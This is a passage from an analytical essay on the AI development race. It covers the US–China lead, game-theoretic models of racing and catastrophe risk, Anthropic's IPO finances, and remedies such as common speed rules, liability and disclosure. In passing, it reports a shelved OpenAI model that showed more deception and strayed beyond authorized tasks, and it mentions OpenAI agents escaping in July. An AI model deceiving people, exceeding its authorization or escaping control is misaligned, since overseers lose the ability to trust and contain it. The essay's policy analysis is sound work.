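| Ars Technica, cited by Doctorow | September | Chinese open models and American frontier models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 16 | Best open and closed models, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
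| Sebastian Raschka | December 3 | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models | About 3 months |
| Sebastian Raschka | December 3 | Amazon's Ergo and the best public closed models | About 6 months |

Raschka's figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and are based on Artificial Analysis' benchmark scores. The measurements use different methods, so they don't prove that the gap shrank during the fall. They also leave out the stronger models that American labs have not released, which probably makes the true lead longer. But a three-month gap leaves little time, and no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

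Delay also costs labs money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Willison (2026), says labs earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals match it. Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball adds that companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI worldwide. If limits cut those sales, American labs might buy fewer chips and lose part of their advantage.

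One reply is that a lead helps safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Suppose American labs are three months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue as before. The Chinese labs catch up after six months. By then the Americans have made three months of progress instead of six, which gives them three extra months for safety work. Stopping completely would gain the same three months sooner. Either way, a three-month lead gives the Americans only three months, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

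Slowing the Chinese labs as well would buy more time. Amodei wants to keep export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. If the controls cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of its usual speed in the same example, the Chinese labs would need 12 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain six months for safety. An American slowdown might itself slow the Chinese labs, because they partly train their models on the answers of American ones. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year assumes that it would.

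Export controls may also make cooperation harder. China called the proposal to pace AI a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar, and that is easier for China to believe when the US is also trying to restrict its access to chips. Beijing has not refused all cooperation, however. In September, the US and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Congress could also tie an American limit to China's progress. It might slow the labs only while the best American model stayed at least two months ahead of the best Chinese one. With a three-month lead and no Chinese slowdown, this would gain just one month, but the US would lose little if China raced ahead, and the limit would last longer if China slowed down too. Officials would have to choose a measure of the lead, and the table shows how much that choice matters. They could also see only the models that Chinese labs chose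 to release, and American labs would have a strong reason to claim that the unreleased ones were better.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which lets a country speed up or slow down as its defenses allow, but says nobody has settled what it would mean in practice.

The objection about China is strongest against long limits on research. A safety test that delays a release by two weeks shortens the lead by at most two weeks, and by less if the lab keeps working on its next model during the test. For longer limits, the main question is how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. If Chinese labs kept improving at the same rate while American ones slowed down, or released a model that was clearly ahead, the case for domestic restraint would be much weaker.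 If they slowed down whenever they had no new American model to learn from, the United States could go considerably slower than the three-month gap suggests without losing its lead.

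## How much of the race comes from the prize and how much from shared risk

Labs go faster both because they want the prize for leading and because they ignore the danger they impose on others, but these causes call for different remedies. Liability addresses the ignored danger but not the prize, so it will reduce racing less than its supporters expect if the prize is the main cause. If ignored danger is the main cause, liability could prevent much of the racing, and Congress would have less need to set speed limits. Compulsory tests don't directly address either cause, while a merger or a common rule on speed could address both.

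Real labs have always faced both causes together, so researchers have built mathematical models to separate them.

### Early models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster ruins every team.

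The prize enters the model as "enmity", meaning how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who builds the AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses

safety = μ / (enmity × number of teams)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Suppose μ and enmity are both 1. Two teams then choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, so it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams falls to zero.

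Shared danger alone does not cause racing in this model. Without enmity, every team chooses complete safety, however many teams there are. This result depends on the assumption that caution has no downside for a team except a lower chance of winning. Caution also costs real labs money and delays their revenue, so they would have some reason to be less careful even if they did not care who led.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows both teams' skill levels, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

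Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Five labs with a fifth of the chips each would therefore move faster in total, and create more danger, than one lab with all of them.

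The three economists also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

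Whether extra computing power makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving every firm more always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A cap on chips could therefore make AGI less safe if a merger had left only two or three labs.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of labs. In the paper's model, each lab decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, and the least careful lab determines the risk for everyone. A single lab is the safest arrangement, and two rivals are the most reckless. Adding more rivals reduces recklessness, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide the winner when more labs compete.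 But by the paper's equilibrium condition, a third lab helps only if the most reckless lab would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

In both models, one lab is better than several, but combining five labs into two reduces the danger in the 2026 model and could increase it in the 2025 one. This is partly because labs in Polborn's 2025 model can restrict their AI without diverting any resources, whereas a firm in the 2026 model has to take staff and chips away from capability research.

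### The price of one more month

None of these models puts realistic numbers on the two causes, but Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

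The main scenario has three labs and an 18-month takeoff period with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These three numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Each lab puts 50 percent into capability research.

Slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a year of that research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. But a slower lab also spends more months operating dangerous systems, which offsets part of the benefit. The value of a month, V, is the net fall in total hazard from a one-month delay. Hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in each month that begins without one. At the labs' racing speed, V is 8.3 percent, so delaying the whole industry by one month would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. V is smaller at slower speeds because labs have already had time to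 learn.

A lab keeps speeding up until V reaches a hurdle, the smallest cut in hazard for which the lab would accept another month's delay. The hurdle depends on four quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a lab prefers money now to money a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ (kappa) is how much a head start helps. Each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by e^κ, where e is about 2.718. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5.
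- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own at the end. Gan sets it at 0.5, and the other half belongs to the labs whoever wins.

Suppose N labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month sooner. It would get its money earlier, which is worth r. The month's lead would also raise its chance at the prize, which starts at 1/N, by κ(N − 1)/N². With three labs, the chance rises from 33.3 to about 35 percent. Multiplying κ(N − 1)/N² by the size of the prize, and dividing by everything the lab expects to own, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N.

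Against this, the lab's haste makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would destroy everything it owns. The lab's own work accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so arriving a month sooner costs it V/N. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

For three labs, Nr is 0.75 percent a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. The other 0.50 is the hazard externality, which arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger. The prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent, bringing the total to about 8.3 percent a month.

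Under a common rule, all the labs arrive at the same time, so going faster does not improve any lab's odds. Whoever sets the rule also counts the danger from every lab. The hurdle, meaning the cut in hazard needed to justify waiting another month, is then just r, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab's hurdle is 33 times as large.

Gan's game has at least two labs, but putting N = 1 into the formula also gives a hurdle of r, because a single lab has nobody to take the prize from and no other lab to share the danger with. This is the simplest argument for merging. But an enforced common rule produces the same hurdle and leaves the companies separate, which weakens the case for merging.

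### What each remedy does in the model

The table lists Gan's results from the most dangerous scenario to the least. Unless the table gives another number, there are three labs.

| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab restrains itself | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
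| Every lab spends 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. The prize's share of this drop depends on which cause one removes first. If speed no longer helps a lab win the prize, the chance falls to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the drop. If labs first start counting all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33 percent, and then removing the incentive to race for the prize accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the drop.

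The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every reason to hurry were three times as strong, and the prize is its biggest reason. Averaging the two orders, Gan attributes about 65 percent of the gap to the prize.

Ideal liability would resemble the scenario in which labs take into account all the danger they add. A fall from 75 to 33 percent is a large improvement, and would be larger if labs also had to account for harm to the public, which the model omits. A real liability rule would achieve less because a lab cannot pay more than it owns.

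A weaker link between speed and the prize would also help. If a head start counted half as much, the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. The link is weaker when customers can switch easily, because a lab that arrives second can still win them back. Rules that kept switching easy might therefore reduce racing without regulating research.

The full common rule would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69, and no American government is likely to accept that while Chinese labs keep working. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is more realistic, since 12 months is roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's catch-up time. It lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent, which is only slightly better than the 53 percent for two racing labs, although the two-lab figure assumes no foreign rival interferes.

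One lab acting alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. If it cuts its capability research almost to zero, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The rivals are still racing each other, but they slow because each now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, and another month's lead adds slightly less to what it already expects to own.

### Safety audits and open publication

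Extra safety work reduces the danger, but labs respond by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing labs raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1 percent.

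Gan applies this result to the White House Accord. Because the accord does not regulate speed, each lab's hurdle stays at about 8.3 percent and the race does not slow. Its audits could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more or better safety work. If the audits made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly 26 to 34 percent of the improvement. Turning the accord into law would make the audits binding but would not change the hurdle.

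This is a fair criticism of any safety minimum that a lab can meet while going as fast as it likes. It is less persuasive against licensing, because Gan's labs never face a review that could block their sales. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, a lab that sped up until its model became more dangerous would risk failing that review and losing the sales it had hurried to win.

The model's most surprising result is that openness could remove both the prize's reward for speed and the hazard externality. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead. With three labs, extra research by one would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and would add a third as much danger. The lab would weigh a third of the gain against a third of the danger, which leads to the same choice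 as weighing all of both. A lab that keeps its findings private gets the full speedup from its research but still counts only a third of the danger.

Open publication would therefore slow the labs as much as a common rule would, without anyone setting a limit. This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information increases risk, because their teams learn how skilled their rivals are without becoming more skilled themselves. The leader therefore still has a lead to protect, whereas in Gan's scenario each finding improves every lab equally.

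What labs actually publish falls well short of this. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and a lab that holds back its best work still has a private reason to hurry. Foreign labs can also read anything American labs publish. The open models that Horowitz and Zuckerberg defend are a weaker form of openness, because a company can release a finished model without disclosing the research behind it.

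### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. Gan assumes that racing labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research and sets κ to produce that figure. Impatience and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent. Gan's model treats the rest as competition for the prize, even if labs actually hurry because their founders want to cure diseases or because they underestimate the danger.

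The results also depend heavily on how dangerous full speed is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the racing hurdle drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. A common rule then reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent. The prize accounts for 69 percent of this smaller gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second. Its average share falls from 65 to 44 percent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

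If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, labs in the model would go that fast even without a prize, because impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make them. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the overall risk from AI, and the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher. But labs act on the risk their leaders believe in, so a chief executive who privately puts the full-speed risk at 10 percent might race just as hard without a prize.

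Each lab in the model also picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it cannot slow down to see whether its rivals follow, or speed up when it catches one cheating. The common rule maximizes the labs' combined profits and leaves out AI's benefits to customers and harm to the public, so the best rule for society could be faster or slower than the 69-month one.

Some evidence for the power of the prize doesn't depend on these inputs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the extreme conclusion that shared danger has no effect on the rivals' decisions, which are driven only by the fear of coming second. However, the paper is mainly about winner-take-all races, and a market in which customers can switch is not winner-take-all.

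In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race could choose a faster, unsafe option that put them at risk. They often chose it even when the personal risk was highest, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. Liability might therefore deter labs less than its supporters expect, since these players took the risk even though they bore it themselves. But they were playing a simplified game, without the lawyers, boards and months of deliberation behind a real lab's decision.

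### Whether labs could slow down without help

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two firms would stop without an agreement.

Both firms advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. Advancing the technology creates the danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and each knows the other is rational, they don't race forever once the danger outweighs the profit from continuing. A firm near that point can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

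Competing firms still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but in several versions of the model they go only a little further. This is a much more hopeful result for separate labs than the 33-fold difference between Gan's hurdles.

Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. Suppose each firm would stop if the other did, but suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops, and learns of a stop only after a delay. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If it is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

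*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does, and α is larger than β.

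The outcome depends on the hazard of racing, λ:

| Hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; the firms cannot keep to a safe pace |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; permanent racing is not stable |

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and safety research can keep up with half of full speed. When both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster. If racing carries a hazard of less than 5 percent a year, both would rather race. At 7 percent, both would prefer that they both keep to the safe pace. But a firm that slows down alone gives up 10 points of growth to avoid a 7 percent hazard, so it keeps racing if it expects its rival to. Above 10 percent, the leader is better off slowing down even if its rival does not.

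In the middle range, the firms are in much the same position as the two labs that share the danger of a skipped test, where each does best by matching the other. The threat of a race can keep both firms at the safe pace. Each keeps to that pace as long as the other always has, and if either speeds up, both race from then on.

Pacing also requires the leader to hold back until its rival catches up, after which both advance together. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that tries this against a rival that never slows down ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced. If real losses were that small, a lab could reasonably slow down first and see who followed.

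Better safety research makes labs race harder in Gan's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the safe pace, so the firms gain less by exceeding that pace and can agree to keep to it at lower levels of danger.

The papers disagree most about how competitors respond when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. In Gan's model, competitors barely react to a small slowdown, though they would slow down in response if the prize were larger and speed up if it were smaller. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all the labs would collapse, because each would gain by speeding up again.

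Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether labs can respond to each other. Labs in Gan's model cannot punish a rival for breaking a pledge, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Real labs can change course within months, which supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. But there are at least five of them, they hide their most advanced work, and nobody can tell them exactly where the safe threshold lies, all of which supports Gan's pessimism.

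A rough calculation combines the two approaches. Spread evenly over 18 months, Gan's 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a hazard rate of about 0.92 a year, compared with an upper cutoff of 0.10 in the example above. At Gan's rate, if safety research can keep up with development at half speed, racing would be stable only if a year of full-speed development multiplied a lab's own profit more than sixfold. The calculation is rough partly because Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months, but it suggests that labs which believed in a 75 percent risk, and could see and trust each other, would probably slow down without being forced to.

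If the companies keep racing, their leaders may think the danger is much lower, expect enormous profits, or doubt that their rivals would stop. Outside evaluators could help reduce that doubt, but they would do little to slow a company that expected to multiply its profit sixfold or thought the danger was small. Slowing that company would still require a binding rule.

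## Whether pressure from investors and the market for talent would remain

A binding rule could stop a lab from releasing a model too early. But the lab would still have to pay for the data centers it had reserved, its investors would still want growth, and its researchers could still leave for a competitor.

### From data centers to release dates

Frontier labs commit to buying computing power years ahead, so a lab that releases a model late has the same bills and less money from customers and investors to pay them.

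Anthropic is a useful example of how this works because it had to publish its finances before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The table draws on the amended filing of November 2, as described in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The fundraising figures come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

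| Anthropic in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Revenue, July to September** | $17.0 billion (a year earlier: $1.4 billion) |
| **Operating loss, July to September** | $0.6 billion |
| **Spending commitments, nearly all for computing** | $895.4 billion |
| **Cash, short-term investments and available credit, end of September** | $146.6 billion |
| **Private funding round, May** | $65 billion |
| **IPO and private share sale, November** | $107.3 billion |

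Spread evenly over about two decades, the commitments would come to about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is higher, at about $68 billion, but it also has to cover staff and other costs. Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay others.

Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent, or $441 billion, of the $630 billion in computing contracts listed in its original October filing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June, and that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

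A more cautious lab could wait for the revenue before reserving the chips, but it would pay more for them. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which it said costs significantly more than computing power under its multiyear contracts. That spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity were the two main reasons it went from an operating profit to a loss.

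Falling behind also seems to cost a lab money quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter but only 47 percent in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models being weaker for a time than those of OpenAI and others. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue growth, and some people blame summer. Prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4 percent on the news. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that would be $60 billion, more than three times the quarter's revenue.

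Still, Anthropic could afford to wait. If its revenue had not grown in the following quarter, it would have taken in about $8 billion less than if revenue had risen another 47 percent. That is roughly a twentieth of the money it had available in September, before the IPO brought in more. The loss would grow in later quarters because revenue would be rising from a lower base, but one late model would not bankrupt the company. Investors press Anthropic mainly because of what they expect it to earn later.

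### Anthropic sells shares and OpenAI waits

Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO on June 1, days after private investors valued it at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time. Fortune (2026) reported that one reason to file first was to set the benchmarks for judging the other company. Evan Schlossman, whose fund owns part of OpenAI, said he would check how Anthropic defined its revenue, then look at where it would get computing power for the next 18 to 24 months. Investors who ask about computing power reward a lab for reserving chips early.

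Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Before ringing the opening bell the next day, Amodei said AI would go very differently if people were "obsessed with safety" than if they paid it little attention.

Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But by Mowshowitz's reading, it also played down the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He says it presented pacing as something the whole industry must do together, and recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan, without which it would lose to its rivals. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety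 policy considers AI to be dramatically speeding up progress. Its shareholders have therefore invested in a plan that depends on the kind of research Amodei wants to slow.

Altman took the opposite course in September, ruling out a 2026 IPO for OpenAI on safety grounds. He said the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*).

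Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for delaying its IPO. In June, *The New York Times* had reported that the company was leaning toward a delay, partly because SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its own IPO. OpenAI still needs money from private investors, so waiting doesn't free it from investor pressure. But while it stays private, it has no public share price that could fall when it announces a delay to a model.

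### What directors owe shareholders

Directors have more legal freedom to slow down than people often suppose. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly, carefully and without a conflict of interest. An ordinary company's board could delay a model because an accident might ruin the company, but it would have more trouble defending a delay that it admitted would only cost shareholders money. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled that the directors of Craigslist, a for-profit company, could not defend a policy that they admitted was not meant to increase the company's value for shareholders.

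Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which changes this duty. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This protects a board that wants to slow down, but does little to make a reluctant board do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

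OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, with a stricter duty on safety. When it restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a condition that its directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. The directors still decide which questions count as safety and security.

Public shareholders also can't vote out Anthropic's board. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but many employees have most of their wealth in it. Investors therefore influence Anthropic less through votes than through the share price, which affects how cheaply it can raise money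 and how wealthy its employees are.

### Pay, shares and departures

Competition for researchers became much more expensive in 2025, when Meta began building a new AI team. In June, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people could expect offers near that size. *The New York Times* reported that Meta had won over Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, by doubling its offer to about $250 million over four years. Meta also hired Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and he became its chief scientist.

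Anthropic's IPO has since made much of its staff rich. Its roughly 5,300 employees hold shares worth a combined $232 billion, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, but the money is very unevenly spread. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that at least 400 early employees have $100 million or more.

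Bloomberg's estimates are higher, averaging $72 million per person at Anthropic and almost $126 million at OpenAI (quoted in Battelle, 2026, *What Will You Do With All That Money?*). An average of $72 million for 5,300 people would total about $380 billion, so the two Anthropic estimates must count different shares or different people.

If news of a slowdown cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper. This gives staff a reason to oppose a delay, or at least not to ask for one. But someone with $40 million can afford to resign over safety or ignore a rival's offer. Many of the employees who signed the July letter held shares that a slowdown might devalue, so money does not determine everyone's opinion.

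The listing has made these questions more pressing inside the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension between people who came for the mission and people who hoped to profit from the IPO. Anthropic has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore). On the day trading began, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what the new wealth would mean for the company. A wave of departures would hurt Anthropic whatever the cause, and might push it to offer even more.

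Many researchers also want to use the strongest models and test their ideas on large numbers of chips, so a lab that slows down alone may lose them even if it pays as well as its rivals. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. This doesn't show whether they moved for Anthropic's models, its shares or its attitude to safety.

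Departing researchers remember which expensive experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a new employer months, even if they copy no secret files. California, where most of the labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A lab that makes a discovery therefore has a reason to use it before someone leaves. Researchers who change labs also spread safety methods and narrow the lead a lab can gain by hurrying. Overall, their movement could speed up the race or slow it down.

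### Whether releases show the pressure

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model while Google kept releasing new ones. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

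OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that a lab can turn down a release it expected to make money from, even in a close race. It also fits Altman's claim that staying private helps, because he had ruled out a 2026 IPO about two weeks earlier. But OpenAI gave up fairly little. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, at most about seven weeks after the shelved model was due. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its agents escaped in July, so it might have made the same decision even if it had been public.

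Google's release of four models in seven weeks is weak evidence of pressure from investors. Google can pay for much of its AI work with advertising profits, so it depends less on new investors than Anthropic or OpenAI does. If the need to raise money were the main reason for quick releases, Google should have been the slowest of the three. Competition for customers explains its pace more easily.

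The number of releases is also a poor measure of safety. Four small improvements may be less dangerous than one large one, and according to Artificial Analysis, Google at first limited one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users. Outsiders can't tell whether Google was compromising safety to move faster without knowing which tests, if any, it shortened or skipped.

Investors may have less influence over whether a lab makes a concession than over how large it is. In November, the month of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei revealed the company's delay in pretraining, so the prospect of new shareholders did not prevent it. But investor pressure may help explain why Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he proposed for the industry.

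A harder test would come if delaying a release made Anthropic miss its quarterly revenue target. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to find out whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority in such a quarter. Anthropic has not yet faced that test as a public company.

### Which remedies reach these pressures

Merging the labs into a government project would change their finances the most. Congress could pay for the project without expecting revenue to grow, and no American rival could hire its researchers. But the government would have to take over the labs' computing contracts or pay to end them, and Anthropic's alone come to $895 billion. It would also have to persuade newly rich researchers to stay. If it offered them shares in a joint venture, their wealth would again depend on how fast the project moved.

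Compulsory tests and speed limits would ease both pressures by making every lab wait. A researcher could not escape the limit by moving to another American lab. Labs would still owe payments for computing power, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for looser rules. They would have allies, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on AI, according to Axios. A limit that lowered share prices could lose support in Congress within weeks.

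The form of a speed limit affects how much financial pressure it creates. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. The AI Futures Project's proposal would require it to devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to customers, so it could sell much of the computing power it now uses for research. Anthropic might then pay its bills more easily while developing models more slowly. But customers would have to want that much more of the existing models, and a sudden increase in supply would probably push prices down.

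An antitrust exemption would let the labs draft a similar arrangement themselves, but investors in a lab that expected to win could press it not to sign. Voluntary commitments give a chief executive an answer for impatient shareholders, though a weak one if there is no penalty for breaking them. Liability insurance affects investors more directly, because premiums reduce profits every quarter, but it still doesn't account for harm beyond what the company could pay. Leaving competition alone would not reduce pressure from investors or the market for talent, apart from any advantage careful labs have in recruiting.

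### Measures aimed at money and talent

The government could require labs to tell investors more. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic's filing already covers risk at much greater length than Meta's IPO filing, which had 15,600 words on it according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Investors who could read Anthropic's warning about existential risk still paid more for its shares than the company had first proposed, so another warning may not change their behavior.

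More specific disclosure might reduce pressure from investors. A lab could tell them which test results would delay a release, who would make the decision, and how much revenue a three-month delay would cost. Shareholders would then have less reason to panic at a delay and would find it harder to claim that the company had misled them. Labs could also decline to forecast revenue or promise release dates, since American law requires neither.

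Another approach is to change the contracts by law, so that a lab could postpone its payments for computing power when a regulator ordered a pause. Data center owners have their own debts and would charge more for such a clause, or ask the government to share the cost. Some of them also compete with the lab. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud and also buys from SpaceX, so if it paused alone, it would still be paying two of its competitors.

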